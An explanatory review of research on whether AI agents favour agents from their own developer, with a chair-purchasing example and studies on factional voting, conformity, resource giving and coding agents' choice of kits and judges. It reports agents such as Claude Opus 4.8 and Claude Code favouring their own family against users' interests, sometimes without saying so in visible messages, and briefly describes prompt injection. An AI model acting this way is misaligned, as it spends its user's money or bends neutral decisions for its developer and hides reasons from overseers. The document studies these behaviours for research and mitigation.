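# Reducing origin-based favouritism among AI agents from different developers

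## What does it mean to favour an agent for its origin?

AI agents are software systems, most of them built around a large language model, that pursue a goal through a series of actions with little human supervision. Companies use them to buy and sell, write code and negotiate, and they may deal with agents from other developers. Origin-based favouritism occurs when one agent treats another better or worse because of who made it, and the other agent's conduct and ability do not justify the difference. Several design choices might make this rarer. Hiding who made each agent is the most obvious, but it also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible when an agent does harm.

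*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, sets four conditions for calling a system an agent. The system has to make consequential decisions without constant input from its user, break a broad goal into steps, change something outside the conversation (a file, a database, an order), and cope with new tasks and loose instructions. A program that compares hotels, negotiates the rate and pays the deposit could meet these conditions, but a chatbot that only recommends a hotel does not.

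Suppose an office manager tells a purchasing agent built by company P to buy twenty chairs for at most $180 each. Three furniture sellers respond through agents built by companies Q, R and S. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of bargaining between consumer agents, models one such pairing. Both agents know the retail price, but only the seller's agent knows the wholesale cost, and they may not agree on a price below that cost or above the buyer's budget. If a chair retails at $200 and cost the seller $120, the agents can settle on any price from $120 to $180. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) extends the setting to many buyers and sellers, each with preferences that the others cannot observe.

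That gap leaves room for favouritism. The purchasing agent could accept $170 from Q's agent and reject R's offer of $160, and the office manager, who sees only a price under the limit, would have no reason to complain. The setting is plausible. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents acting for 69 of the company's employees made 186 deals over real belongings, worth just over $4,000 in total, without human intervention once the bargaining began.

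### The layers behind an agent

Each agent in the chair market has four layers behind it. The base model produces the text and the decisions. A company builds a wrapper around the model: the system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before anything else), the tools the agent can call, and its default settings. A business then deploys the agent, and the agent serves a user. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) even equates the agent with its wrapper and treats the language model as an outside service that the wrapper calls. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, describes similar layers from the model developer's side. Anthropic trains the model and sets the outer limits. "Operators", who build products on the model, can adjust its defaults within those limits,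 and users can adjust them further as far as the operator allows.

One company may fill several layers, as OpenAI does by supplying both the model and the wrapper of its ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot, which sells business software, runs its Breeze agents only on OpenAI's models and lets its customers fill in templates that determine what each agent does. Staufer and colleagues say that these agents are a joint product of platform and customer, and that neither can fully see what the other contributed.

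An agent's origin consists of the model family it runs on and the company that built and configured it. The business deploying the agent is part of its origin only to the extent that it helped configure it, as HubSpot's customers do, and the user is never part of it. If a seller's agent gives an office manager a discount for ten years of loyal custom, it is favouring a customer, regardless of who built the manager's purchasing agent.

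Two agents can match on one layer and differ on another. Nearly all the agents in the 2025 index ran on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so P and Q may compete while their agents share a base model. Nine of the 30 products let customers choose among models from several providers, so two shops can also rent the same wrapper but run different models in it. In Project Deal, the agents ran on different models from the same developer. Anthropic randomly gave some participants Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, in two parallel runs of the market. Items that Opus sold in one run and Haiku sold in the other fetched $3.64 more on average when Opus sold them. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

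This affects what other agents can learn from an origin label, meaning any marker of origin that they can see. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, note that such information can reach agents through system prompts, agent names and message headers. The bike's buyer would have learned nothing about the difference between the two sellers' agents from a header reading "Anthropic", but would have learned something useful from one reading "Haiku". Favouritism is hard to define partly because an origin label can be useful in this way.

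### Favouritism and justified discrimination

Origin sometimes predicts quality. Suppose the purchasing agent has never dealt with R's or S's agent, but has a record of ten orders with other agents from each company. Nine of the ten orders from R arrived as promised, and eight of the ten from S. With nothing better to go on, it is sensible to expect 90% reliability from R's agent and 80% from S's, and to pay slightly more for R's. Each agent then completes 50 orders and gets 48 right. Combined with the company records, that makes 57 out of 60 for R's agent and 56 out of 60 for S's, or 95% against 93%. The gap has shrunk from ten points to under two. If the purchasing agent still marks S's agent down by ten points, the evidence supports less than two of them, and the rest is favouritism.

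Economists make a similar distinction in labour markets. In statistical discrimination, an employer who knows little about an applicant judges them by the average of their group. In taste-based discrimination, the employer accepts a loss to avoid the group. Statistical discrimination can be accurate and still do damage, because an agent that never wins an order never builds the record that would correct the first impression. The justification for it therefore weakens once better information is easy to get, for instance through one small trial order.

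Shared origin might also be a reason for trust. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), a study of how considerately models treat one another, suggests that a model may have a stronger basis for trusting models from its own family because their reasoning is correlated with its own. This argument has some force when the task is to predict what the other agent will do, though a predictable agent is not necessarily honest. It has much less force when the task is to check the other agent's work, since two copies of one model are likely to miss the same mistakes.

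The definition calls for two checks. The first is to test whether the label affects treatment by changing it while keeping the offer, messages and record the same. The second is to judge whether a careful buyer with the same information and no tie to any developer would have drawn the same distinction to the same degree.

A purchasing agent might refuse to deal with any agent running on a model with a known security flaw. Staufer and colleagues report that security researchers found several prompt-injection flaws in Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, during 2025. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in text that the agent will read. A seller's agent with such a flaw could leak the buyer's payment details, and the purchasing agent could not detect the flaw beforehand from polite messages. Refusing to deal with it is justified discrimination, but only if the refusal targets the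 layer where the flaw lies. Comet's flaws were found in a browser product, and another company's agent might run on the same base model but handle untrusted web pages quite differently. A ban on the whole model family would then exclude agents that nobody has shown to be vulnerable. The purchasing agent also has to apply the rule to agents from its own model family.

The refusal should also end when the developer repairs the flaw, so someone has to announce the repair. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns this kind of duty by layer. Model developers should supply verifiable facts about the model and signal material changes to it, while deployers should manage the agent's credentials and renew them after such a change.

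A harder case concerns compatibility rather than danger. Suppose a fourth seller joins the market with an agent that P also built. P's agents exchange orders in a compact format that they parse without error, whereas R's agent writes free text that the purchasing agent sometimes misreads. Shared standards might remove the difference, but adoption was patchy at the end of 2025. In the index, 20 of the 30 agents supported the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and only six, all of them enterprise platforms, supported the Agent-to-Agent protocol for messages between agents. If the purchasing agent prefers the P-built seller, but the preference disappears once R's agent adopts the same format, the format was the cause. The size of the preference also matters. If misread orders cost the buyer $2 a chair on average, paying $2 more to avoid them is fair. If the purchasing agent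 pays $10 more, the misread orders don't justify the other $8.

Even the fair $2 always goes to P's own agents, and P designed the format. R can adopt the format if P publishes it, but if P keeps it private to hold off rivals, P still gains an advantage in the market even though the purchasing agent has done nothing wrong.

### Where favouritism sits

The chair market can therefore favour P's agents even though no agent in it prefers them. Favouritism can come from an agent's own choices, from defaults its developer set, or from a platform's rules on which agents may enter, and fixing one of these may not affect the others.

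The most familiar place to look for favouritism is in an agent's own choices. In Project Deal, one agent was allowed to buy itself a small gift and chose 19 ping-pong balls. The seller's agent expressed delight that they would go to "a fellow Claude". But every agent in that market was a Claude, so no outsider lost a deal, and friendly language doesn't show that the buyer got a lower price. Cassel and colleagues provide firmer evidence. They found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for their own families, while Grok 4.3 showed less. Favouritism can also harm the user. *Value Leakage* (2026) says a model's values "leak" when they shape its answer against what the user wants. It infers pro-Anthropic values of this kind in Claude models, but acknowledges that such inferences can be mistaken. An office manager who wants cheap chairs, for example, is harmed by such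 a leak if they pay extra because of the seller's origin.

Defaults take effect earlier, as when P ships its purchasing agent with a list of sellers to contact that puts P's own customers first. The agent would then favour them by following instructions. A developer can also set a default based on conduct instead of origin. Anthropic wants Claude to be courteous to other agents as long as they are courteous in return, and lets it be suspicious of agents that turn adversarial. Its example is a negotiation against an agent that may or may not be another Claude, and it gives the agent no privilege for being one. This default doesn't guarantee how Claude will behave, though, given how Opus 4.8 leaned in the experiments just mentioned.

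A platform's rules can exclude some developers' agents before any agent exchanges a message. The clearest real case comes from the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). On 15 October 2025 Meta barred other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from the interface that connects businesses to WhatsApp, leaving only its own Meta AI. It let rivals back in on 4 March 2026 for a fee, which the Commission considered equivalent in practice to the ban. In June, before ruling on the merits, the Commission ordered Meta to restore the earlier free access within five working days as an interim measure. Meta had argued that technical pressures justified the exclusion. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected that argument in its decision, which can bind Meta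 for up to three years. These assistants talk to people rather than to other agents, but a furniture marketplace could use the same kind of rule to shut out R's and S's agents, and hiding labels from the purchasing agent would not restore their access.

### What a refusal to help costs

Models of cooperation reduce such dealings to a bare exchange. In the donation game, a form of the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each decide whether to help the other, and neither knows the other's choice in advance. Helping costs the helper c and gives the other agent b, with b greater than c. Say the purchasing agent has discovered that one batch of chairs is faulty. Passing the warning to another buyer's agent costs it 1 point in time and computing, and saves the other agent 3 points. The other agent holds a similar warning about desks. With c = 1 and b = 3, the payoffs are:

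| | The other agent helps | The other agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Purchasing agent helps** | 2 for each | −1 for the purchasing agent, 3 for the other |
| **Purchasing agent refuses** | 3 for the purchasing agent, −1 for the other | 0 for each |

If the other agent helps, the purchasing agent gets 3 by refusing and 2 by helping. If the other agent refuses, the purchasing agent gets 0 by refusing and −1 by helping. Refusing therefore leaves it better off by exactly c in both cases. The same is true for the other agent, but if both refuse, each gets 0 instead of the b − c = 2 each would get if both helped.

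Helping can earn an agent more than refusing when the two agents may meet again. Let w be the chance, after each round, that they do. If both agents help until the other refuses, each earns 2 a round for an expected 1/(1 − w) rounds. An agent that refuses at the outset gets 3 once and nothing afterwards. Helping earns more when 2/(1 − w) exceeds 3, so w must be above 1/3, or in general above c/b.

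Agents that meet only once have no such future to protect, so they need another way to decide whom to help. An origin label is easy to use for this. It divides the population into an in-group, the agents that share one's label, and an out-group, those that do not. If four developers supply equal numbers of agents to a large market and pairs form at random, agents that all help everyone earn 2 points per meeting on average. If they all help only their in-group, which evolutionary modellers call the ethnocentric strategy, they earn 0.5, because three meetings in four end in mutual refusal. That is still more than the zero they would earn if nobody helped anyone, which partly explains why favouritism could take hold.

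Four design choices might recover the lost points. Designers can hide each agent's origin from its peers, so that they have no label to act on. They can set up a reputation registry that records how identified agents have behaved and is open to agents from every developer, so that agents judge each other by past conduct. They can hand disputes and penalties to an enforcement body that no single developer controls, which makes it less risky to help another developer's agent. And they can adopt common protocols with open access, so that neither a private message format nor a platform's entry rule keeps other developers' agents out.

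## Do AI agents favour agents from their own developer?

Some AI agents favour agents from their own developer. Agents running on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, tend to group by origin when they can see one another's origin labels. Stronger models vary more. Of the five that researchers tested when the models had something to lose, only Claude Opus 4.8 clearly gave more to agents under its own name. Coding agents also tend to pick their own company's products, though in Claude's case most of this tendency came from the wrapper, the software around the model.

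### Factions in games with a shared goal

The broadest evidence on labels comes from Del Giudice and colleagues. They placed 9, 12 or 25 agents from three to five open-weight model families (Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM) in games that the whole group wins or loses together. In Leader Election, each agent votes for a representative every round and sends its vote and a short message to two agents of its choice. The group wins if one candidate gets three quarters of the votes within 20 rounds. In Exclusion, the agents vote one another out. Removing an agent takes about two thirds of the votes, and the group wins when it has shrunk to the size of its smallest family. Neither game rewards an agent when a member of its family wins or survives.

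The researchers changed only what they told the agents about families. Without labels, the prompt introduced each agent as "an agent" and listed its peers by number. With labels, it introduced a GPT-OSS model as "a Gpt agent" and gave the family beside every name on the list. In a third condition, the researchers shuffled the labels so that every agent had a false one. They also repeated the labelled conditions with colours, such as teal and coral, in place of family names.

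To see whether a group had split, the researchers built an agreement graph, which records who followed whom. Suppose agent A sends its vote to agent B in five rounds, and B votes the way A did in three of the rounds that follow. The link from A to B has a weight of 3/5, or 0.6. Dividing by the number of contacts stops a pair from scoring highly just because it communicates often. The researchers then compared the average weight for pairs with the same label and pairs with different labels, counting pairs that never made contact as zero. In nine-agent Leader Election with true labels and equal-sized families, the same-label average was about 2.5 times the different-label average.

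Agents can prefer their own label without dividing into camps, so a second step tested for camps. A standard clustering algorithm sorted the agents into communities by how often their votes matched, without using the labels. The communities were then compared with the labels using adjusted mutual information, a score that is near 0 when the two overlap no more than expected by chance and 1 when they are identical. Each configuration (one game, group size, mix of families and labelling condition) had 50 runs, and counted as factional only if it passed four statistical tests, two on each measure.

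All 24 configurations with true or shuffled family labels passed. None of the 12 without labels did. The scores ranged as follows:

| What agents saw | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| True family labels | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| Shuffled family labels | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.69 |

The figures for shuffled labels compare the communities with the displayed false labels. When the researchers compared the same communities with the true families, only two of the 12 configurations passed. Both had nine agents in families of four, three and two. With those sizes, if every agent gets a false label, all members of one family must get the same false label. Colours also produced factions in every configuration, and the score reached 0.95 in one version of Exclusion.

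The models could not reliably tell when their label was false. When asked which family they belonged to, they repeated the false label in 78% of answers and named their true family in 11%. With no label, they named their family correctly only 35% of the time.

It's less clear that the agents were acting out of loyalty. Some of the clustering may come from agents using labels as a convenient way to count votes and build a majority. They had to agree on one candidate, and apart from their numbers, the only visible difference between them at the start was the label. In one run with shuffled labels, a Qwen model whose prompt called it a Gemma urged two others to join "a unified GPT front", even though its own label wasn't GPT.

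If so, it worked poorly. Groups with true labels needed 30% more rounds on average and generated 55% more tokens, the fragments of text that models produce. Their success rate was 81%, against 96% without labels. That comparison leaves out Exclusion with 25 agents, which groups rarely solved without labels (8 of 100 runs) and never solved with them. Labels reduced success only from 100% to 96% in nine-agent Leader Election, but from 82.5% to 50% in 12-agent Exclusion.

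In a further experiment, agents could vote for a peer whose answer looked right, which is a better reason than a label. The groups worked through GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with known answers. Each agent stated its answer, the group elected a representative as before, and the representative's answer became the group's. Factions still formed when labels were visible, and the share of questions the groups got right fell from 82% to 75% with nine agents and from 72% to 64% with twelve. This makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to agents having nothing else to base their votes on.

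The result also held when the researchers removed Gemma, and when they gave all the models the same sampling settings, which control how random a model's output is. But the models were fairly small. Agents also gave up nothing of their own by backing a same-label candidate in any of these games, so the experiments don't show whether an agent would make a sacrifice to favour its own family.

### Wrong answers from the right family

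An agent can also favour models from its own family by believing them too readily. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's psychology experiment, in which people heard everyone else in a room give an obviously wrong answer before their own turn came. The study tested 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Each model first answered a multiple-choice question alone. If it answered correctly, it saw the question again in a new conversation, after the scripted answers of seven other participants, who all chose the same wrong option. The conformity rate is the share of trials in which the model switched from its correct answer to the majority's wrong one.

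With no labels, the models conformed in 13.3% of trials. In the family condition, each answer carried a family label, and the prompt told, for example, a Llama model that it was a Llama model taking part alongside other Llama models and GPT models. The models conformed in 16.4% of trials when all seven wrong answers came from their own family, and in 6.9% when all seven came from GPT models.

The fall is statistically significant (p = 0.007). The rise isn't (p = 0.086), although ten of the 12 models moved in that direction. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, accounts for much of the uncertainty. It followed the unlabelled majority 40.8% of the time, far more than any other model, and conformed less under every kind of label. The rise becomes significant without it, but a result that depends on excluding a model after seeing the results is weaker evidence than one from all 12. The study therefore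 has stronger evidence that models distrust other families than that they trust their own, although its title emphasises trust.

That distrust does not seem specific to GPT, even though GPT was the outside family in every trial. When the researchers used a second set of labels and assigned the models to a meaningless "Group Blue", a wrong majority from "Group Green" persuaded them only 4.2% of the time, an even larger fall.

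Distrust was useful here because the majority was always wrong. To see what happens when an outsider is right, the researchers had one of the seven participants give the correct answer. These are the conformity rates for the family labels:

| Who gives the wrong answer | No one dissents | Own-family dissenter | GPT dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own family | 16.4% | 15.5% | 21.6% |
| GPT models | 6.9% | 3.2% | 7.1% |

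A correct answer from a GPT model made the subjects more likely to adopt their own family's wrong answer. This effect is significant when averaged over the three kinds of label in the study (family, colour, and AI versus human). In Asch's experiment with people, by contrast, a single dissenter cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Suppose six sellers' agents built by P tell the purchasing agent that a chair is fireproof, and R's agent correctly says that it isn't. On these results, the purchasing agent could be more likely to accept the false claim than if R's agent had agreed with the others.

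These figures all come from models that had to reply with a single letter. When Soffer and colleagues asked for written reasoning first, conformity without labels dropped to 6.7%. Conformity was 8.1% when the wrong majority came from the model's own family and 4.7% when it came from GPT, and neither differs significantly from 6.7%. The backfire effect of a GPT dissenter was also no longer significant. The only family-label effect that remained was that a dissenter from the model's own family reduced conformity to a GPT majority to 3.3%, which moved the models towards the right answer.

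This offers some reassurance about agents that negotiate or write code, since they often reason before they act, but the evidence is limited. The models already conformed little once they reasoned, so a label had less room to show an effect. Believing a wrong answer is also different from keeping resources for one's own side, and a model at a high reasoning setting still showed a large preference when it came to resources.

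### Paying to help another agent

Cassel and colleagues ran the experiments closest to the donation game. They paired Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in every combination and displayed each agent's true model name. In two of their settings, one agent held all the resources, and the other could do nothing without a gift and had nothing to offer in return.

The first setting was a shared system for running software tests. One agent controlled the capacity and had exactly enough for its own six batches of tests. The other agent had twelve batches that each needed much less capacity. Giving up a quarter of the capacity would have let the other agent run all twelve, but left the first agent short by one and a half batches. The instructions didn't ask the agents to share or to compete. Opus gave capacity to another Opus in 75% of sessions and to the other four models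 in 26%. In a repeat of the Opus pairing with 40 new sessions, Opus gave capacity in 67.5% of them.

In the second setting, two agents ran purchasing desks in the same department. The first had $12,382 and a shopping list that cost $12,245. The second had no money and a list of eight items costing $1,987 in total, so funding the second desk meant giving up at least one item from the first desk's list. When Opus ran the first desk, it funded the second in 45% of sessions if another Opus ran it and in 21% if a different model did.

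The purchasing experiment also included the label swap that the definition of favouritism requires. In 320 further sessions, the researchers paired Opus with either another Opus or GPT-5.5 and labelled the recipient as one or the other, whichever model it actually was. Recipients labelled Opus got the money 55% of the time, compared with 21% for those labelled GPT-5.5. The recipient's actual model made almost no difference (37% for Opus, 39% for GPT-5.5).

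Expected competence doesn't seem to give a neutral buyer a reason to draw the same distinction, because Opus rated both models' capability at about 75 out of 100 and the second desk only had to buy the eight items on its list. Opus may have trusted one name more than the other, but its visible messages don't mention this. The distinction is close to favouritism in the strict sense, and Opus made it at a high reasoning setting.

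The other models didn't show a similar preference:

| Giver | Test capacity, to same model | Test capacity, to others | Purchasing money, to same model | Purchasing money, to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75% | 26% | 45% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 94% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 85% | 15% | 6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 50% | 98% | 0% | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | 100% | 98% | 8% | 3% |

Averaged over all five models, agents gave test capacity to their own model in 83% of sessions and to other models in 80%. For purchasing money, the averages were 13.5% and 11.5%. Neither difference is significant. Some of these null results are weak evidence, because GPT-5.5 and Kimi gave test capacity to nearly everyone and purchasing money to almost no one, which left little room for a preference to appear. Grok appeared to disfavour other Grok agents, but at least for test capacity, this may be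 because Grok recipients asked for it less often than the others.

Two more results count against a general rule that agents favour their own developer's agents. In a setting where agents shared a queue for graphics processors, Opus gave up 22.5% of its jobs for another Opus and 17.7% for other models, but the difference isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In another setting, Opus monitored conversations and could step in when one agent abused another. At first it seemed to protect agents under its own name more often, in 85% of cases against 63%, but a larger rerun found a gap of less than three percentage points. Gemini's preference for its own family came mainly from settings where it could comfort or offer to help a struggling agent.

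Someone reading an agent's messages could easily miss this kind of preference. Summaries of Opus's reasoning mentioned the other agent's model in 21 of the 40 repeat sessions with test capacity, but its visible text did so in one.

When Opus favours another Opus, it is also favouring a copy of itself, which isn't quite the same as favouring Anthropic's agents. The best hint that its preference extends beyond copies of itself is that, when designing experiments on other models, Opus showed modestly more concern for Claude Sonnet 4.6, another Anthropic model, than for models from other developers.

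### Which products and judges agents pick

Coding agents make a more commercial version of this choice when a user asks for a program that relies on a language model, because they have to decide whose model the program will call. *The Quiet Bundling*, a 2026 study from the newsletter Free Systems, began with a classroom program that sent questions to five models and had a "chairman" summarize their answers. The researchers noticed that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, always made Claude the chairman. They then collected about 3,600 decisions from Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3.

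The agents first graded 25 pieces of code of varying quality, each attributed at random to Claude, Codex, a human or nobody. The grades showed no meaningful favouritism. Claude graded code about equally whether it carried Claude's name or Codex's. Codex slightly favoured code carrying its own name, but both agents gave their highest marks to code they believed a human had written.

The agents behaved differently when they had to choose a supplier. The researchers gave Claude Code and Codex 25 programming tasks that needed a language model and let them choose the software kit. Claude Code used Anthropic's kit more than 80% of the time, and Codex used OpenAI's almost every time. When the researchers described the rival's kit as faster and better documented, and added invented performance figures, Codex mostly switched, but Claude Code still chose Anthropic's kit 88% of the time.

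In the last experiment, the agents chose a model to act as judge for tasks such as certifying an election or arbitrating a contract. When given no list of candidates, both almost always chose a model from their own developer. When the prompt recommended the main rival, Codex usually followed the recommendation, but Claude Code still chose Claude 92% of the time.

The researchers then ran Opus 4.6 without the Claude Code wrapper:

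| Claude Opus 4.6 | Inside Claude Code | Without the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Appoints Claude as judge when the prompt recommends a rival | 92% | 7% |
| Chooses Anthropic's kit when the prompt praises OpenAI's | 88% | 16% |

With a free choice of kit and no wrapper, the model used Anthropic's only 22% of the time and chose OpenAI's on most runs. The base model was the same with and without the wrapper, so the wrapper must account for most of the difference. It probably affects the choice of kit through a list of "skills" that Claude Code gives the model. One of these skills switches on when the model works with Anthropic's kit, and in a reasoning trace Claude cited it as a reason to stay with Anthropic. No trace showed which part of the wrapper affected the choice of judge, and the researchers had no unwrapped version of Codex for comparison.

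An agent's preference for its own developer's kit may be partly fair. If Claude Code comes with instructions for Anthropic's kit, it may write more reliable code with that kit, much as P's agents make fewer mistakes with P's message format. Claude was also right to be suspicious of the performance figures, which were made up, though the study didn't test whether it would have been as suspicious of equally flattering figures about Anthropic. These justifications don't apply well to the choice of judge, where no software has to fit together and the agent puts its own developer's model in charge of a decision that should be neutral.

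There is also evidence against the null result on grading. In *Value Leakage*, Claude Code and Codex scored answers that all came from one model but were labelled with different models' names. Claude Code gave higher scores to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o, and Codex did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. Both agents also gave higher scores to answers labelled with the names of more capable models, so they were probably treating a name partly as a sign of quality. That can't explain why they ranked Claude Opus 3 and GPT-4o in opposite orders.

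The two studies may disagree because the agents graded different kinds of work. The code samples ranged from bad to good, and a grader can check code for errors. Written answers that all come from one model vary less, so the name may affect their grades more. Neither study tested this explanation. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex, so even a simple remedy needs testing on each agent.

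### What the experiments leave open

These results can't be meaningfully ranked by their percentages because each study measured a different behaviour. Del Giudice and colleagues measured whose vote an agent follows when it loses nothing by following. Soffer and colleagues measured whose answer a model accepts, and *The Quiet Bundling* measured whose products an agent builds into its user's software. An agent can do well on one measure and badly on another. Claude Code, for example, graded rival code fairly but then appointed Claude as judge. A company that tests its purchasing agent only on grading could miss a strong preference in what the agent buys.

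Until recently, the largest gap in the evidence was that no test had leading closed models interact under their real names with something to lose. Cassel and colleagues have filled much of that gap, but in their tests each agent met only one other at a time. Opus could share money with a GPT agent or keep it all, but it never had to choose between a GPT agent and another Claude that both wanted the same money. The purchasing agent with three quotes does face that choice. Favouritism could be stronger there, because helping one seller means turning another away, or weaker, because the quotes are easy to compare.

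The agents in the purchasing experiment also worked for the same department. Sharing the budget arguably served the department's interests, since giving up one item paid for eight others. By contrast, an agent that pays a seller $10 too much for a chair is spending its own user's money to benefit another company, which might restrain it. No experiment here put a real customer's money at risk or let the agents build up a record of past dealings, although *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) discusses the role of stakes and reputation in group favouritism more generally.

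Finally, the labels in these experiments named models or model families. No experiment labelled agents by the company that built the wrapper while keeping the model constant, even though the wrapper made such a difference to Claude Code. We therefore don't know whether a purchasing agent built by P would treat Q's agent differently if it learned that the two run on the same base model, or on different ones. A direct test would give the purchasing agent two quotes, swap the sellers' labels while keeping the prices and records fixed, and measure how much more of its user's money it spends to deal with its own developer's agent.

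## Does the favouritism come from the label, past conduct or expected similarity?

Past conduct seems to matter most, at least when favouring someone requires the agent to give something up. In the experiments that best separate the causes, agents favoured their group mainly because they had seen its members favour one another, and the label alone had a smaller effect. Expected similarity works differently, in that an agent may help another because it expects them both to reason alike and so make the same choice.

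Suppose a purchasing agent built by developer P keeps giving better terms to a seller's agent that P also built. It may be reacting to P's label in the message header. It may have picked up the habit from watching P's agents give one another discounts for months. Or it may reason that an agent so similar to itself will be generous if it is. Its deals would look the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Hiding the header would stop a reaction to the label. It might not change a habit, because the purchasing agent already knows which sellers use P's agents. If the agent helps only those it expects to think as it does, hiding the header could leave it helping nobody, because it might no longer be able to identify them.

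### Separating the label from the history

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Yujiao Chen of MIT built societies of agents to measure how much of their favouritism came from a label and how much from experience. Each society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between two others, one from each group. Each agent had a log of what it had given and received, and of which group everyone belonged to. Chen then asked each agent to divide another ten points between two candidates, again one from each group, and varied one thing at a time, such as whether the agent could see its log or the candidates' labels. Chen tested 15 OpenAI models and, in a smaller repeat, three Claude models.

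Favouritism in these tests is the in-group candidate's points minus the out-group candidate's. The cue effect is how much favouritism increases when an agent without a log sees the labels. The history effect is how much further it increases when the agent sees its log as well. Suppose an agent with neither labels nor a log gives each candidate 3 points and keeps 4. With labels, it gives the in-group candidate 4 and the out-group candidate 2, so the cue effect is 2. With labels and a log, it gives them 8 and 1, so favouritism is 7 and the history effect is 5.

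That agent could keep points for itself. In another version of the task, which resembles earlier experiments of this type, agents had to give all ten points away. This difference mattered more than anything else Chen varied. Twelve of the OpenAI models had a large cue effect when they couldn't keep points, with a median of about 6, and it fell to about 2 when they could. The history effect grew instead. It was typically about 1 point when giving was free, but 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 models when giving had a cost. These are the results for six of the 18 models:

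| Model | Cue effect, giving is free | Cue effect, giving has a cost | History effect, giving is free | History effect, giving has a cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

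When agents lost nothing by giving points away, history could add little, because agents on many models already gave 80% to 100% of the points to the in-group based on the label alone. An agent that must give everything away and knows only each candidate's group also has little else to go on. In one check, agents gave all ten points to a single candidate in more than half of the decisions. That share fell to 25% when Chen deleted a sentence telling agents that they would receive nothing either way, and to zero when agents could keep points.

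The factions that Del Giudice and colleagues found, and the conformity that Soffer and colleagues measured, also came from agents with nothing at stake. Those effects might shrink if agents had to give something up to take sides. But a label can still affect their choices when they do. Claude Opus 4.8 gave up real capacity and money for recipients labelled Opus, although it had no record of past dealings to learn from.

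The difference may be partly because Chen's groups did not represent different developers. Each society ran on a single model, so the Blue and Gold agents had the same origin and their group names meant nothing. A model may respond to a name like "Claude" or "GPT" based on what it learned about that name in training, and the effect could well exceed 2 points. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 showed no cue effect in Chen's tests, but we can't infer from that how it would treat an agent labelled "Opus".

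The history effect, by contrast, grew with experience on most models. GPT-5.6 Terra was close to its limit after two rounds, while GPT-4.1's favouritism was still growing after ten. When Chen introduced two new agents with no record except a log line giving their groups, a shared history also increased favouritism towards the one from the favoured group on 13 of the 15 OpenAI models. A purchasing agent that has seen P's agents help one another might therefore favour a P-built seller it has never dealt with.

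The size of the history effect depends on the prompt, especially for weaker models. When Chen rewrote the rules in plain prose, the effect fell from 3.77 to −0.10 for GPT-4.1 mini. It stayed above 2 for nine stronger models under all four wordings, so the finding is much more reliable for them.

### Copying what the group does

A shared history could make an agent loyal to its group, or it could just show the agent how its group behaves. To tell these apart, Chen replaced the logs with scripted ones. In a polarised history, each group favoured itself. In an egalitarian history, everyone split their points evenly. In a reversed history, the agent saw its own group favour the other group. A loyal agent should still favour its group a little after an egalitarian or reversed history.

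After an egalitarian history, every OpenAI model showed between 0 and 1.6 points of favouritism. After a reversed history, all 15 models favoured the out-group. The agents copied the behaviour they had seen, and would copy generosity to outsiders about as readily as favouritism.

A further script set an individual's record against its group's. The groups still favoured themselves overall, but the particular in-group candidate had given the agent at most two points out of ten each time, while the out-group candidate had given it at least eight. Eleven of the OpenAI models sided with the generous outsider. The four smallest sided with the stingy member of their own group. In the table, a negative number means that the out-group candidate received more:

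| Model | Polarised history | Egalitarian history | Reversed history | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
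| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

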